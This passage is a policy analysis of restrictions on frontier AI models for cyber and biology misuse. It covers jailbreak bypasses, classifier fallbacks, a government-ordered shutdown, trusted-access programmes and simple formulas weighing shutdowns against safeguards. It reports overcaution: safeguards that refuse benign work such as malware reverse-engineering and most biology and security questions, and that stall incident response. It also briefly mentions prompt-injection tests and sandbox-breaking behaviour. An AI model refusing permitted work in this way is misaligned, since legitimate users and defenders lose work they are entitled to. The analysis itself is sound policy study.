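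When a software maker publishes a repair, attackers can use it to find and exploit the flaw before users receive the update. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) of Epoch AI report in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* that GLM-5.3 used published repairs to the Firefox browser to work out the underlying flaws and build working attacks on six recent releases. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing. Since every public repair can give attackers another clue, finding flaws faster helps only if updates also reach users faster.

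In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) argued in June that it was already too late to keep such abilities from attackers. He cited a warning to organisations to get ready, issued by the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries. The Kimi K3 results a month later suggest that his conclusion was premature, because the best models were still far ahead at writing exploits. That lead lasted at least until GLM-5.3 came out in August.

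By autumn, both attackers and defenders had more resources. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) reconsiders his view of those risks after a run of critical flaws in widely used software such as PHP and GitLab, which some people called "Black October". He sees the strain on the people fixing the flaws as a sign that the system is working, but he expects the surge in newly found flaws to take a long time to level off.

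Z.ai draws the opposite conclusion from the same facts, arguing that open-source developers and small security teams should have strong defensive tools too, instead of depending on a few companies to choose who gets them. This is a serious objection to a long restriction. A lead helps only the defenders who have the model, and a small team without access to Mythos waits as long as the attackers do. Commerce's June order had an even worse effect for two weeks, because it took Mythos 5 away from the approved organisations without affecting the attackers' other tools.

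Restrictions also stop people who don't try very hard. Three-quarters of the participants in Gray Swan's competitions never broke a single model, even though they had signed up to do so. Someone who wants to humiliate a classmate with a fake image may lose interest if the tool requires a credit card.

How much access restrictions help depends on who does the damage. Suppose a model attracts 900 casual misusers and 100 persistent ones, and a restriction stops 80% of the first group but only 10% of the second. It would stop 730 of the 1,000 people, but if each persistent misuser does ten times as much harm as a casual one, it would prevent only about 43% of the harm. Restrictions therefore work best against abuse that many people commit on impulse, such as sexualised images, and worst against a well-funded espionage group, which can buy a false identity or run GLM-5.3 on its own computers.

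## What do safeguards and restrictions cost legitimate users?

When a classifier flags a harmless request to Fable 5, the user usually gets an answer from Claude Opus 4.8 instead. During the June 2026 shutdown, Fable 5's users had to use Opus 4.8 or another company's model for everything. In both cases, users lost Fable 5's advantage over the next best model, so the two losses can be roughly compared.

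At launch, the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions. At a rate of 5%, false alarms would take 360 days (18 ÷ 0.05) to affect as many sessions as the 18-day shutdown did. But false alarms mostly affect people in a few professions. If 3 of every 100 users worked in security, and the classifier flagged all of their sessions and 1% of everyone else's, the overall rate would still be only about 4%.

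| User | Cost of the safeguards | Cost of the shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Office worker | An occasional answer from a weaker model | Fable 5, for 18 days |
| Biologist | Almost all biology help at first, and professional research help even after August | Fable 5's help with everything else |
| Security team without special access | Most security help at first | Fable 5's help with everything else |
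| American organisation with Mythos 5 | Very little, since Anthropic lifted the cyber safeguards | Mythos 5, for two weeks |

### Blocked requests since June

Outside testers found higher rates of refusal and fallback than Anthropic's average, probably because their tests contain more science than ordinary use does. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of tasks in Artificial Analysis' general index. It refused about 35% of the long tasks in Agents' Last Exam. Vals AI, another testing company, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

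Developers who used the API got no answer to a flagged request unless they had switched on the fallback. On the science test GPQA Diamond, Vals AI measured 93.18% accuracy when Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 refused, and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. Given that difference, Fable 5 must have refused more than a third of the questions. On Vals AI's broader index of useful work, counting refusals as failures lowered the score by only 0.22 points.

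The classifier Anthropic added in June to block the technique in Amazon's report made matters worse for programmers. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* compares the model's scores at launch and after its return.

| Type of task | At launch | After the return |
|---|---|---|
| Integration work in software engineering | 61.3% | 59.3% |
| Debugging with data from running systems | 69.7% | 50.3% |
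| Professional services | 43.6% | 43.3% |

The steady score for professional services suggests that the classifier caused the drop in debugging, since a weaker underlying model would probably have done worse at everything. Fable 5 still beat Opus 4.8 on the software tests overall, by 54.8% to 45.3%.

Anthropic has since reduced the interruptions. Its August update cut biology handovers by about 85%, but the company said Fable 5 still "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development". Fable 5.1 then cut cyber interventions in Claude Code by about 60% per session. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in early tests of Fable 5.2, cyber blocks fell by about 60% again and biology blocks by about 40%. Anthropic says Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as Fable 5.1's.

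If the two reductions in cyber blocks multiply, users of Fable 5.2 see about 16% as many of these blocks as users of Fable 5 did (0.4 × 0.4). This estimate is rough because Anthropic measured the second reduction across more products than the first. It also doesn't show how many of the remaining blocks are mistakes.

The safeguards can also interrupt work that has nothing to do with security. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 technical tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, although they are the same model. Anthropic attributes the gap of three or four tasks to interventions by an earlier, less precise version of its cyber safeguards. The blogger paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, points out that the tasks cover subjects such as physics simulation and formal proofs, and that none involve cybersecurity.

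A handover to the fallback model can leave an innocent user more exposed to someone else's attack. Anthropic tested how well Fable 5.1 resists prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads for its user. According to paddo, the strongest attacker in the coding tests failed against all 2,826 answers that came from Fable 5.1 and succeeded only when the fallback model answered. Such tests trigger the classifiers far more often than ordinary work does, so they exaggerate how often users would face this risk.

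### Refusals during an emergency

A weaker answer may only annoy a programmer, but a refusal can delay a security team while an intruder is inside its network. In *The safety penalty*, an article for Cisco's threat research group Talos, Bianco (2026) complains of models that won't unscramble malware or explain a working exploit. Anthropic's rules for Fable 5 classify reverse-engineering malware as benign, so blocking that task is probably a mistake even by the company's standards.

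Bianco's main example is the July break-in at Hugging Face. The company's usual cloud model refused to help investigate, so it turned to the open-weight GLM-5.2, and the switch delayed its response. Hosting open-weight models is Hugging Face's business, and Bianco doubts that most organisations could make the same switch during a crisis.

Bianco advises security teams to track how often their models refuse and to keep a fallback ready, or to use a model that doesn't refuse. He calls the aim "operational sovereignty", meaning the defender has the final say over what its AI may do. The advice is sensible, but he exaggerates when he claims that defenders increasingly get no capability advantage in return for the restrictions. Leading open-weight models were still months behind closed ones on cyber tasks that summer. A team that switches permanently to a model that doesn't refuse could miss flaws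 that a stronger model would find.

### The privacy cost of keeping data

Compulsory 30-day retention affected organisations that had arranged for Anthropic to keep none of their data, but not ordinary consumers, whose conversations the company already stored. Some of these organisations couldn't easily accept the change. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that a business may have to notify all its customers and update its contracts when it adds a company that stores their data. Many regulated firms must also limit who can see privileged legal documents or drug safety reports.

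*Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that Microsoft restricted its employees' use of the models. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic would have kept a copy of the foundation's secret questions. The data retention policy therefore also left the public with less independent evidence about the model.

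According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, no employee can read stored conversations by default, but approved reviewers can open them in limited cases, such as after an automated flag. Anthropic may also keep flagged data for more than 30 days. A false alarm can therefore expose an innocent firm's documents to a reviewer and cause them to be kept longer.

Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* raises the possibility of government access to customers' prompts, noting that the 30 days match a period in the June executive order. The match is weak evidence, because the order's period applies to the government's early access to models, not to customers' prompts. Anthropic's promise to tell officials about significant patterns of misuse is a better reason for concern, though the company could do this without sharing innocent customers' data.

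Businesses had enough bargaining power to win an exemption from data retention for eligible customers within three months. Willing reports that OpenAI had already, in August, announced Private Safety Processing, its own way to monitor for misuse without keeping customers' data. Organisations that Anthropic hasn't declared eligible must still accept retention or do without the Fable models.

### What customers lost in June

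The shutdown removed Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from Anthropic's apps, its API and the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Subscribers had expected two weeks of Fable 5 at no extra charge and got less than four days. When the model returned, Anthropic included it in most paid plans for another week and let subscribers use up to half of their weekly allowance on it. Customers of the three cloud services had to wait for Anthropic to restore access there separately.

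Security firms mostly complained of lost time. In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026), Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, said companies had been using Mythos to find vulnerabilities and test their defences before attackers caught up. More than a hundred executives, from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google, wrote to the administration that its order had "taken the best models away from defenders". These accounts don't include the number of repairs the shutdown delayed, so the size of the loss is unknown.

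Even without a full shutdown, a ban on foreign nationals would have been hard on security teams, which often include engineers from several countries. Gloster warned that it could split teams, slow repairs and push people towards less visible workarounds. Josh Kamdjou, who runs the email security company Sublime Security, also opposed restricting Mythos for now, but he thought models might eventually be able to do enough harm to justify restrictions.

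### Foreign companies and the risk of losing access

Foreign customers learned that another country's government could take away a tool they relied on, without notice. SC Media UK's *What US AI Restrictions Mean For UK Security Leaders* quotes the lawyer Fiona Phillips, who contrasts the order with export controls on computer chips, which generally set out restrictions in advance, so companies can plan their contracts around them.

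The British executives interviewed by SC Media UK recommend treating an AI model like any other outside service that could fail. Chris Newton-Smith, who heads the compliance company IO, says few businesses have tested how they would cope without their usual model. The British government also has a stake in this, because its National Cyber Security Centre is launching Cyber Shield, a plan to use frontier AI in national defence.

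A second supplier helps only if the same government can't cut it off. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are all American, so a British company that switched between them would still be exposed to US export law. Downloading an open-weight model removes that risk, because nobody can withdraw the copy. But the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so a company using them would depend on Chinese developers for future versions, and the best American one is weaker. For now, foreign companies have to give up some capability to get a model they fully control.

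### Trusted access

Developers try to reduce the burden on legitimate users by giving vetted users a model with fewer safeguards. OpenAI does this for defenders through a programme called Daybreak, and Anthropic offers several routes to such access.

| Route | Who can use it | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing | Protectors of critically important infrastructure that meet strict security requirements | Mythos, with cyber safeguards lifted |
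| Cyber Verification Program | Security teams that apply and are working on systems they are authorised to protect | Opus and Sonnet with fewer safeguards; Mythos since the autumn |
| Life Sciences Verification Program | Life science professionals who apply | Mythos with safeguards designed for professional research |
| Claude Security | Customers on the Claude Enterprise plan | Results of Mythos scans, without direct use of the model |

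By June, Anthropic was extending Glasswing to organisations in more than 15 countries, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Foreign organisations fell behind again in September, two months after the export controls ended, when Mythos 5.1 came out and only a set of American organisations could use it. Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on access for everyone else.

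Small teams and volunteers can also miss out, even though much of the world's software depends on code that volunteers maintain. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a $35 million fund to help, paid in credits for using Claude. The credits go to organisations that secure open-source projects, so an individual maintainer benefits only if one of those organisations chooses to help their project.

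The defenders who did get access found thousands of vulnerabilities with Mythos Preview, and they have found more with later versions. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has used successive Claude models all year. Its engineer Brian Grinstead told Anthropic that each round had left fewer and subtler bugs, yet Mythos 5.2 still found roughly twice as many as Mythos 5.1.

Anthropic also tested whether its models could rediscover 1,829 published vulnerabilities. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6%, and Opus 5.5 without safeguards found 81.3%. A defender limited to Opus would have missed nearly twice as many as one using Mythos (18.7% compared with 10.4%). The gap could differ for unknown vulnerabilities, since models may have learned about published ones in training.

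### Stolen and abused accounts

Vetting checks an organisation when it applies, but someone else may use its account later. Criminals have already used stolen Claude keys to run attacks, and a key to Mythos would be more valuable. A dishonest employee could also misuse the organisation's account without stealing a key.

Anthropic's main answer is to share Mythos's results with more people than it allows to control the model directly. In Claude Security, the model scans a company's own code and returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs, and a person must approve each repair. The user can't ask Mythos to write an exploit. This greatly limits what a thief could do with the account, but a list of unrepaired flaws would still be useful for planning an attack on that company.

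The design also limits honest users. A penetration tester needs to try attacks, which a tool that only suggests repairs can't do. Such users still have to apply for direct access, where the risk of abuse is greatest.

### Who should choose the users?

Anthropic chooses its partners in consultation with the US government, and in June officials approved the first customers for GPT-5.6. A developer can see how an account behaves, while intelligence agencies may know that an applicant has ties to a hostile state. When the White House objected to a South Korean telecommunications company's access to Mythos, the dispute was over that kind of information.

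The government and Anthropic also have interests that could distort their choices. Neil Chilson, a former technology official at the Federal Trade Commission, told Bloomberg Government that AI companies would end up "competing for political favors" instead of trying to please their customers. An administration could also favour friendly companies or use access as leverage over allies. Anthropic earns money from the customers it admits, and the easiest way to get Mythos to scan your code is to buy the company's Enterprise plan.

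Anthropic wants legislation that applies equally to all frontier developers and a transparent process that gives defenders certainty about access. Whoever makes the decision, published criteria would let a hospital in Canada find out in advance whether it qualifies, and would make it harder to exclude the hospital for political or commercial reasons. The government would probably have to keep some of its evidence about foreign ties secret, so a rejected applicant would also need an independent reviewer with access to that evidence.

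## When does a shutdown reduce misuse more than safeguards do?

A shutdown stops everyone who is misusing a hosted model, but the safeguards have already stopped some of those people, and the rest can turn to another model. How much a shutdown adds depends on four quantities:

- A, the number of attempts at misuse during the time the model would be offline;
- s, the share of attempts that get past the safeguards;
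- d, the share of those that the developer catches before they do harm;
- r, the strength of the best substitute, from 0 (useless) to 1 (as good as the model).

Assume that everyone who is stopped turns to the substitute. An attack with the substitute counts as r of a fully assisted attack, so if r is 0.3, ten such attacks do as much harm as three with the model. Without a shutdown, A × s × (1 − d) attacks go ahead with the model's full help. A shutdown turns each of them into a weaker attack, so it prevents the equivalent of

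A × s × (1 − d) × (1 − r)

fully assisted attacks. Here are two illustrative cases, each with 1,000 attempts in a month and r = 0.3.

| | Strong safeguards | Weak safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Share that get past the safeguards (s) | 2% | 80% |
| Share of those caught before harm (d) | 50% | 10% |
| Attacks with the model's full help | 10 | 720 |
| Attacks that a shutdown prevents | 7 | 504 |

People whom the safeguards stop use the substitute with or without a shutdown, so they add to the total harm but don't affect the last row. The total is equivalent to 307 fully assisted attacks with strong safeguards (10 + 0.3 × 990) and 804 with weak safeguards (720 + 0.3 × 280). A shutdown lowers either total to 300.

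Raising the weak safeguards to the strong level would therefore prevent 497 attacks, nearly as many as the 504 a shutdown would prevent, while keeping the model available. The main reason to shut down a model with weak safeguards is that strengthening them takes time.

### Substitutes for attackers and defenders

As substitutes improve, a shutdown achieves less, however weak the safeguards are.

| Strength of the substitute (r) | Attacks prevented, strong safeguards | Attacks prevented, weak safeguards |
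|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 720 |
| 0.3 | 7 | 504 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 288 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 72 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

r also depends on the task. It is probably close to 1 for writing phishing emails. It was close to 0 for taking full control of Chrome's JavaScript engine in July 2026, when the open-weight model Kimi K3 never managed to do so in tests.

In June, Anthropic and the US government were in effect estimating r for different things. Anthropic tested what the reported bypass had produced and found that other models could produce it too. For those outputs, r is 1, so a shutdown would prevent nothing. Officials believed that the bypass gave access to the full abilities of Mythos, which no other public model had. If they were right, r was much lower and the shutdown could have prevented a great deal of misuse.

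A shutdown also takes the model away from defenders. Suppose defenders would stop 20 attacks a month with the model and 6 with the substitute. The shutdown then lets through 14 more attacks a month. After accounting for these, the shutdown prevents a net 490 attacks a month if safeguards are weak, but adds a net 7 if they are strong.

If r is the same for attackers and defenders, it affects the size of the result but not whether the shutdown helps. With D for the number of attacks that defenders would stop with the model, the net benefit is

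(1 − r) × [A × s × (1 − d) − D]

As long as r is below 1, the shutdown helps only if attackers benefit more from the model than defenders do. The security professionals who signed June's open letter thought defenders benefited more from Fable 5. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, they didn't dispute that a jailbreak existed, but argued that taking the model away from security teams did net harm.

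Defenders may also be slower to find a substitute. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) studies a closely related decision, whether to withhold an open-weight model. A spy agency or a rich criminal group can steal weights, distil a hosted model or buy access through a middleman, while a hospital's security team usually can't. In the paper's baseline, sophisticated attackers take an average of 1.05 years to get an adequate substitute, and defenders take 1.43 years. After one year, 61% of the attackers would have one, compared with 50% of the defenders.

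These times are assumed rather than measured. Commey's simulations also account for casual misusers, who have few other ways to get a strong model, and for the permanent harm from released weights, which nobody can recall. Each of the paper's four release policies, from controlled access to nearly unrestricted weights, performs best under some assumptions, so the paper is more useful for identifying what a government should measure than for choosing a policy.

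A government can avoid much of the loss to defenders by exempting organisations that it or the developer has already vetted. The June order didn't exempt them until its third week.

### What the formula leaves out

Some people give up when they lose access. If half of the people a shutdown stops never try the substitute, the shutdown prevents 8.5 attacks when the model has strong safeguards and 612 when it has weak ones. The gain is small with strong safeguards because they have already deterred most of the people who give up easily.

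Being caught may also end an attacker's plans for good, for instance if the developer's report leads to an arrest. A shutdown then prevents less misuse overall, because attackers who would have been caught instead use a substitute that may have no monitoring. With strong safeguards, there are ten such attackers, and their attacks using the substitute are equivalent to three fully assisted ones. This lowers the shutdown's benefit from 7 to 4.

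Treating s as a fixed share is another simplification, because patient attackers get through more often. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) measures time instead. Its quantitative model assumes that novices make the same harmful requests in the same order as they would to an unprotected assistant, but spend longer getting each one answered, and it estimates the extra time from red-teamers' results. The method suits a developer that wants to know how much delay its safeguards cause, but it needs far more data than officials are likely to have in an emergency.

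Counting attacks also gives a rare disaster the same weight as an ordinary attack. If one fully assisted attack in 1,000 becomes a disaster 10,000 times as harmful as an ordinary attack, the average harm per attack is about 11 times that of an ordinary one. A shutdown that prevents only seven attacks may then be worth the lost work and annoyed customers. But the attacks that defenders stop could include disasters too, so a large possible harm doesn't automatically favour a shutdown.

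### Acting on incomplete evidence

The best argument for a quick shutdown is that officials often can't know s when they have to decide. Suppose they hear of a bypass and think there is a 90% chance that it is minor, which leaves the model in the strong case, and a 10% chance that it is universal, which puts it in the weak case. The expected number of attacks that a month's shutdown would prevent is

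0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 504 ≈ 57

Nearly 90% of that benefit comes from the less likely possibility. If the shutdown also lets through the 14 attacks that defenders would have stopped, it is worth doing whenever the chance of a universal jailbreak is above about 1.4%. The threshold would be higher if the calculation included losses to ordinary users.

By the same arithmetic, the model should go back online once testers establish that the bypass is minor, because the expected benefit of the shutdown then falls from 57 attacks prevented to 7, which is less than the loss to defenders. A reported jailbreak can justify a pause of a few days for testing without justifying an open-ended ban.

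*Deployment Corrections* (2023), a paper on how developers should respond to dangerous incidents, cites emergency shutdowns of nuclear reactors and the circuit breakers that halt trading on stock exchanges as precedents from other industries. The comparison is limited because reactor operators have instruments that show when a limit has been passed, and traders know the circuit breaker's rules in advance, whereas in June there was no instrument for measuring a jailbreak's severity and no published limit.

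The paper also describes a hypothetical case in which a full shutdown is the right response. A company's filters have worked for six months when another developer's powerful model leaks. People use the leaked model to invent attacks faster than the company can repair its filters, and dangerous information starts to get out, so s in the formula is high and rising. The company considers keeping its approved customers online but decides that attackers could break into their accounts, so it removes the model for everyone. It then trains its defences against the leaked model, tests them and restores service.

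Someone still has to decide when a real case has reached that point. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) quotes Connor Leahy of the advocacy group ControlAI, who compares regulators to referees and argues that the industry should never have that role, however capable the government is now. That is a good reason to give officials the power to decide, but it doesn't make their first judgement reliable.

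A policy framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June lists several options for lawmakers, including a compromise in which the government would normally have to ask a court for a remedy but could impose a provisional one itself if a catastrophe were imminent. The provisional remedy would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. The government could therefore act quickly on thin evidence, but would bear the burden of improving it.

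### Does a shutdown discourage reporting?

In *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, an article for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy institute, Maldonado (2026) warns that companies may become less open about their models' weaknesses if the government responds to disclosures with recalls. Unreported jailbreaks stay unrepaired, which raises s. In the strong case, if s doubled from 2% to 4% for a month, the extra harm would equal seven fully assisted attacks, the same amount a month's shutdown prevents, and companies could stay less open for much longer than a month.

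A shutdown's effect on people's willingness to report a jailbreak depends on who found it. An independent researcher loses little if a model goes offline and may enjoy the attention. The developer loses a product, and an investor like Amazon, whose researchers found the bypass in Fable 5, also stands to lose. Another investor in that position might now hesitate to tell the White House about such a finding.

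But developers had reasons to avoid reports even before any government shut down a model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars' warning that a record of known dangers could help people sue the developer for negligence. The shutdown also seems to have improved reporting in one way, because Anthropic opened its public channel for cyber jailbreaks soon afterwards. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say outside pressure is why that channel is so much more open than the company's programme for chemical and biological jailbreaks.

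One company's response is weak evidence about the industry, and a channel for outsiders doesn't show whether the company tells officials everything it learns. Maldonado proposes protecting the confidentiality of what companies disclose to the government. A law could go further by requiring developers to report serious jailbreaks and penalizing them more for hiding one than for having one, so that they would have less to gain from silence.

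### Restricting the best-defended model

Shutting down a well-defended model can send people to models with worse safeguards. Gleave told Axios that "you're only as safe as the least safe model on the market". In its tests, FAR.AI found that the cost of breaking a model varied more than a hundredfold between companies.

Suppose a rival company offers an equally capable model with weak safeguards, so r is 0.8 instead of 0.3. Shutting down the well-defended model would then prevent only two attacks (10 × 0.2). Shutting down the rival's model would prevent far more, because its misusers would have to choose between a model that blocks 98% of attempts and a much weaker substitute.

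Maldonado would therefore require the government to show that a capability isn't already available from open-weight or foreign models before it restricts an American hosted one. The principle is right, but the comparison takes time, so requiring it before any restriction could make an emergency power useless. Anthropic published its own tests of other models after the shutdown had begun. A better rule might allow a short pause first and require the comparison before the government can extend it.

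The government argued in June that Fable 5 had no equal. When a model is uniquely capable, strong safeguards may matter less than r does, because the few attackers who get through gain something they can't get elsewhere. That argument was reasonable for Mythos-level abilities, but only if the bypass had unlocked them.

A shutdown can also strengthen the substitutes over time. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* describes European politicians' alarm at depending on American models. It also notes that the order made Anthropic cut off allied governments a week after the president had insisted in a memorandum that no company should be able to cut off an AI system that American forces rely on. If foreign customers respond by moving to open-weight models, the developers of those models will have more users and money, and the next shutdown will prevent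 less misuse.

### Do developers need the threat?

A developer loses sales and receives complaints because of its safeguards, but other people suffer most of the harm from misuse. Commey models this with a private laboratory that maximises its profit minus χ times the harm, where χ is the fraction of the harm that the laboratory itself bears.

Suppose a better classifier would cost a developer $20 million and prevent $100 million of harm. If the developer bears only 10% of that harm (χ = 10%), the classifier saves it $10 million, so it has no financial reason to use it. Now suppose weak safeguards also raise the chance of a shutdown by five percentage points, and a shutdown would cost the developer $300 million. The classifier then saves another $15 million in expected shutdown losses, which brings the total savings to $25 million, more than the classifier costs.

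The results in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* fit the claim that some developers invest too little in safeguards, since competitors already had defences in use against every weakness FAR.AI found. But Anthropic and OpenAI began building their defences before the US government had shut down any model, so reputation, business customers' demands or the companies' own convictions were evidently enough to motivate them.

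The threat of a shutdown encourages developers to improve safeguards only if good safeguards make a shutdown less likely. In the example, the $15 million comes from the five-point difference in the chance of a shutdown. If that chance were the same either way, the threat would give the developer no financial reason to improve its safeguards. The June order applied to one of the two best-defended models in FAR.AI's comparison, and the government took no comparable action against Grok 4.5. A developer could conclude that the safest course is to stay on good terms with the White House. A published standard would give it a better reason to improve its classifiers.

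Governments could also threaten developers with penalties other than a shutdown. The options in Anthropic's framework include fines for releasing models with poorly controlled risks and a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrects a violation. A ban on new releases would worry any company in a close race with competitors, and existing users would keep their access.

### Recalls and emergency patches

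Critics and supporters of the June order both called it a recall, but it differs from an ordinary recall because misusers want the dangerous product and will look for another. The owner of a car recalled for faulty brakes wants a safe car, so that recall works without anyone having to consider r.

Faisal Hoque's *You can't recall AI like a defective drug* discusses Senator Richard Blumenthal's proposal to model AI oversight on the regulation of medicines. The title is right about open-weight models, whose copies stay in circulation. But a hosted model is easier to recall than a drug, because the developer can withdraw it from every user within hours.

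It is also easier to repair. When a software company publishes a patch, its customers have to install it, and many take months. A developer can change a hosted model's classifiers for everyone at once. This makes emergency patching the better comparison for most jailbreaks, and Maldonado bases a procedure on it:

1. The government tells the developer about the jailbreak in confidence.
2. The developer gets a fixed period to repair its safeguards and show that the repair works.
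3. Officials impose restrictions only if that fails, starting with narrow ones.

The second step is the most likely to fail, because a patch may block the reported technique but miss a variation of it. The tests therefore need to include attempts to adapt the jailbreak. Each day without a shutdown also allows more misuse, equivalent to about 17 fully assisted attacks in the weak case and less than a quarter of one in the strong case.

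### Responses short of a shutdown

*Deployment Corrections* lists many milder measures. A developer can block certain users or serve only approved ones, cap the number of prompts, shorten the text the model can consider at once, or remove its access to tools. The next table applies a few responses to the weak case over 30 days, using assumptions that are only illustrative.

| Response | Assumption | Attacks prevented | Cost to legitimate users |
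|---|---|---|---|
| Full shutdown | None | 504 | Everyone loses the model |
| Three-day deadline to fix | Safeguards then reach the strong level | 447 | More false alarms |
| One capability off | 80% of misuse depends on it | 403 | Some lose that capability |
| Verified users only | Verification stops 70% of misusers | 353 | Unverified users lose the model |

These measures work better together. Switching off the capability during the three-day repair raises the total prevented from 447 to about 488, or 97% of what a full shutdown would prevent. Legitimate users lose one capability for three days instead of the whole model for a month.

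Each of these measures can fail. A deadline doesn't help if the developer can't find a fix in time. Switching off a capability requires a classifier that recognises requests on that subject. This is easier than judging whether a request is malicious, but a jailbreak that disguises the subject will still get through. Limits on unverified users don't stop someone with a stolen key. A full shutdown is still the right choice if all of these measures fail, or if a single attack could be so harmful that the remaining 3% is unacceptable.

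Maldonado argues that the June dispute's end proves narrower options existed, since Mythos 5 came back first for about 100 vetted American institutions. That is persuasive for Mythos 5, whose users were already few and known, but it doesn't show that anyone could have vetted Fable 5's users in a weekend.

The AI Kill Switch Act, Lieu's bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would have officials consider requiring developers to prepare such measures in advance, including slowing a model down, disabling a capability and moving users to an earlier version. An order could only follow an incident and would have to be proportionate to it. The developer could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, and a request not answered within five days would count as refused. The order would stay in force in the meantime, and defying it could cost the developer up to $20 million a day.

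Minimum safeguards would apply to every developer before release. CSIS finds that state and foreign rules for frontier models already share four requirements: developers must have a safety framework, publish it in some form, assess the model's dangerous capabilities and take measures to reduce the risk. None of these requirements specifies how resistant the safeguards must be, which FAR.AI's proposed standard tries to do.

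Requiring a minimum level of safeguards could prevent more misuse than shutting down a well-defended model. Suppose the well-defended model from the earlier example has an equally capable but badly defended rival. The 990 attackers whom the first model stops use the rival, at r = 0.8. If a minimum standard made the rival as hard to misuse as the first model, most of them would have to fall back on a substitute with r = 0.3. This would prevent the equivalent of up to 495 fully assisted attacks (990 × 0.5), compared with two from shutting down the well-defended model.
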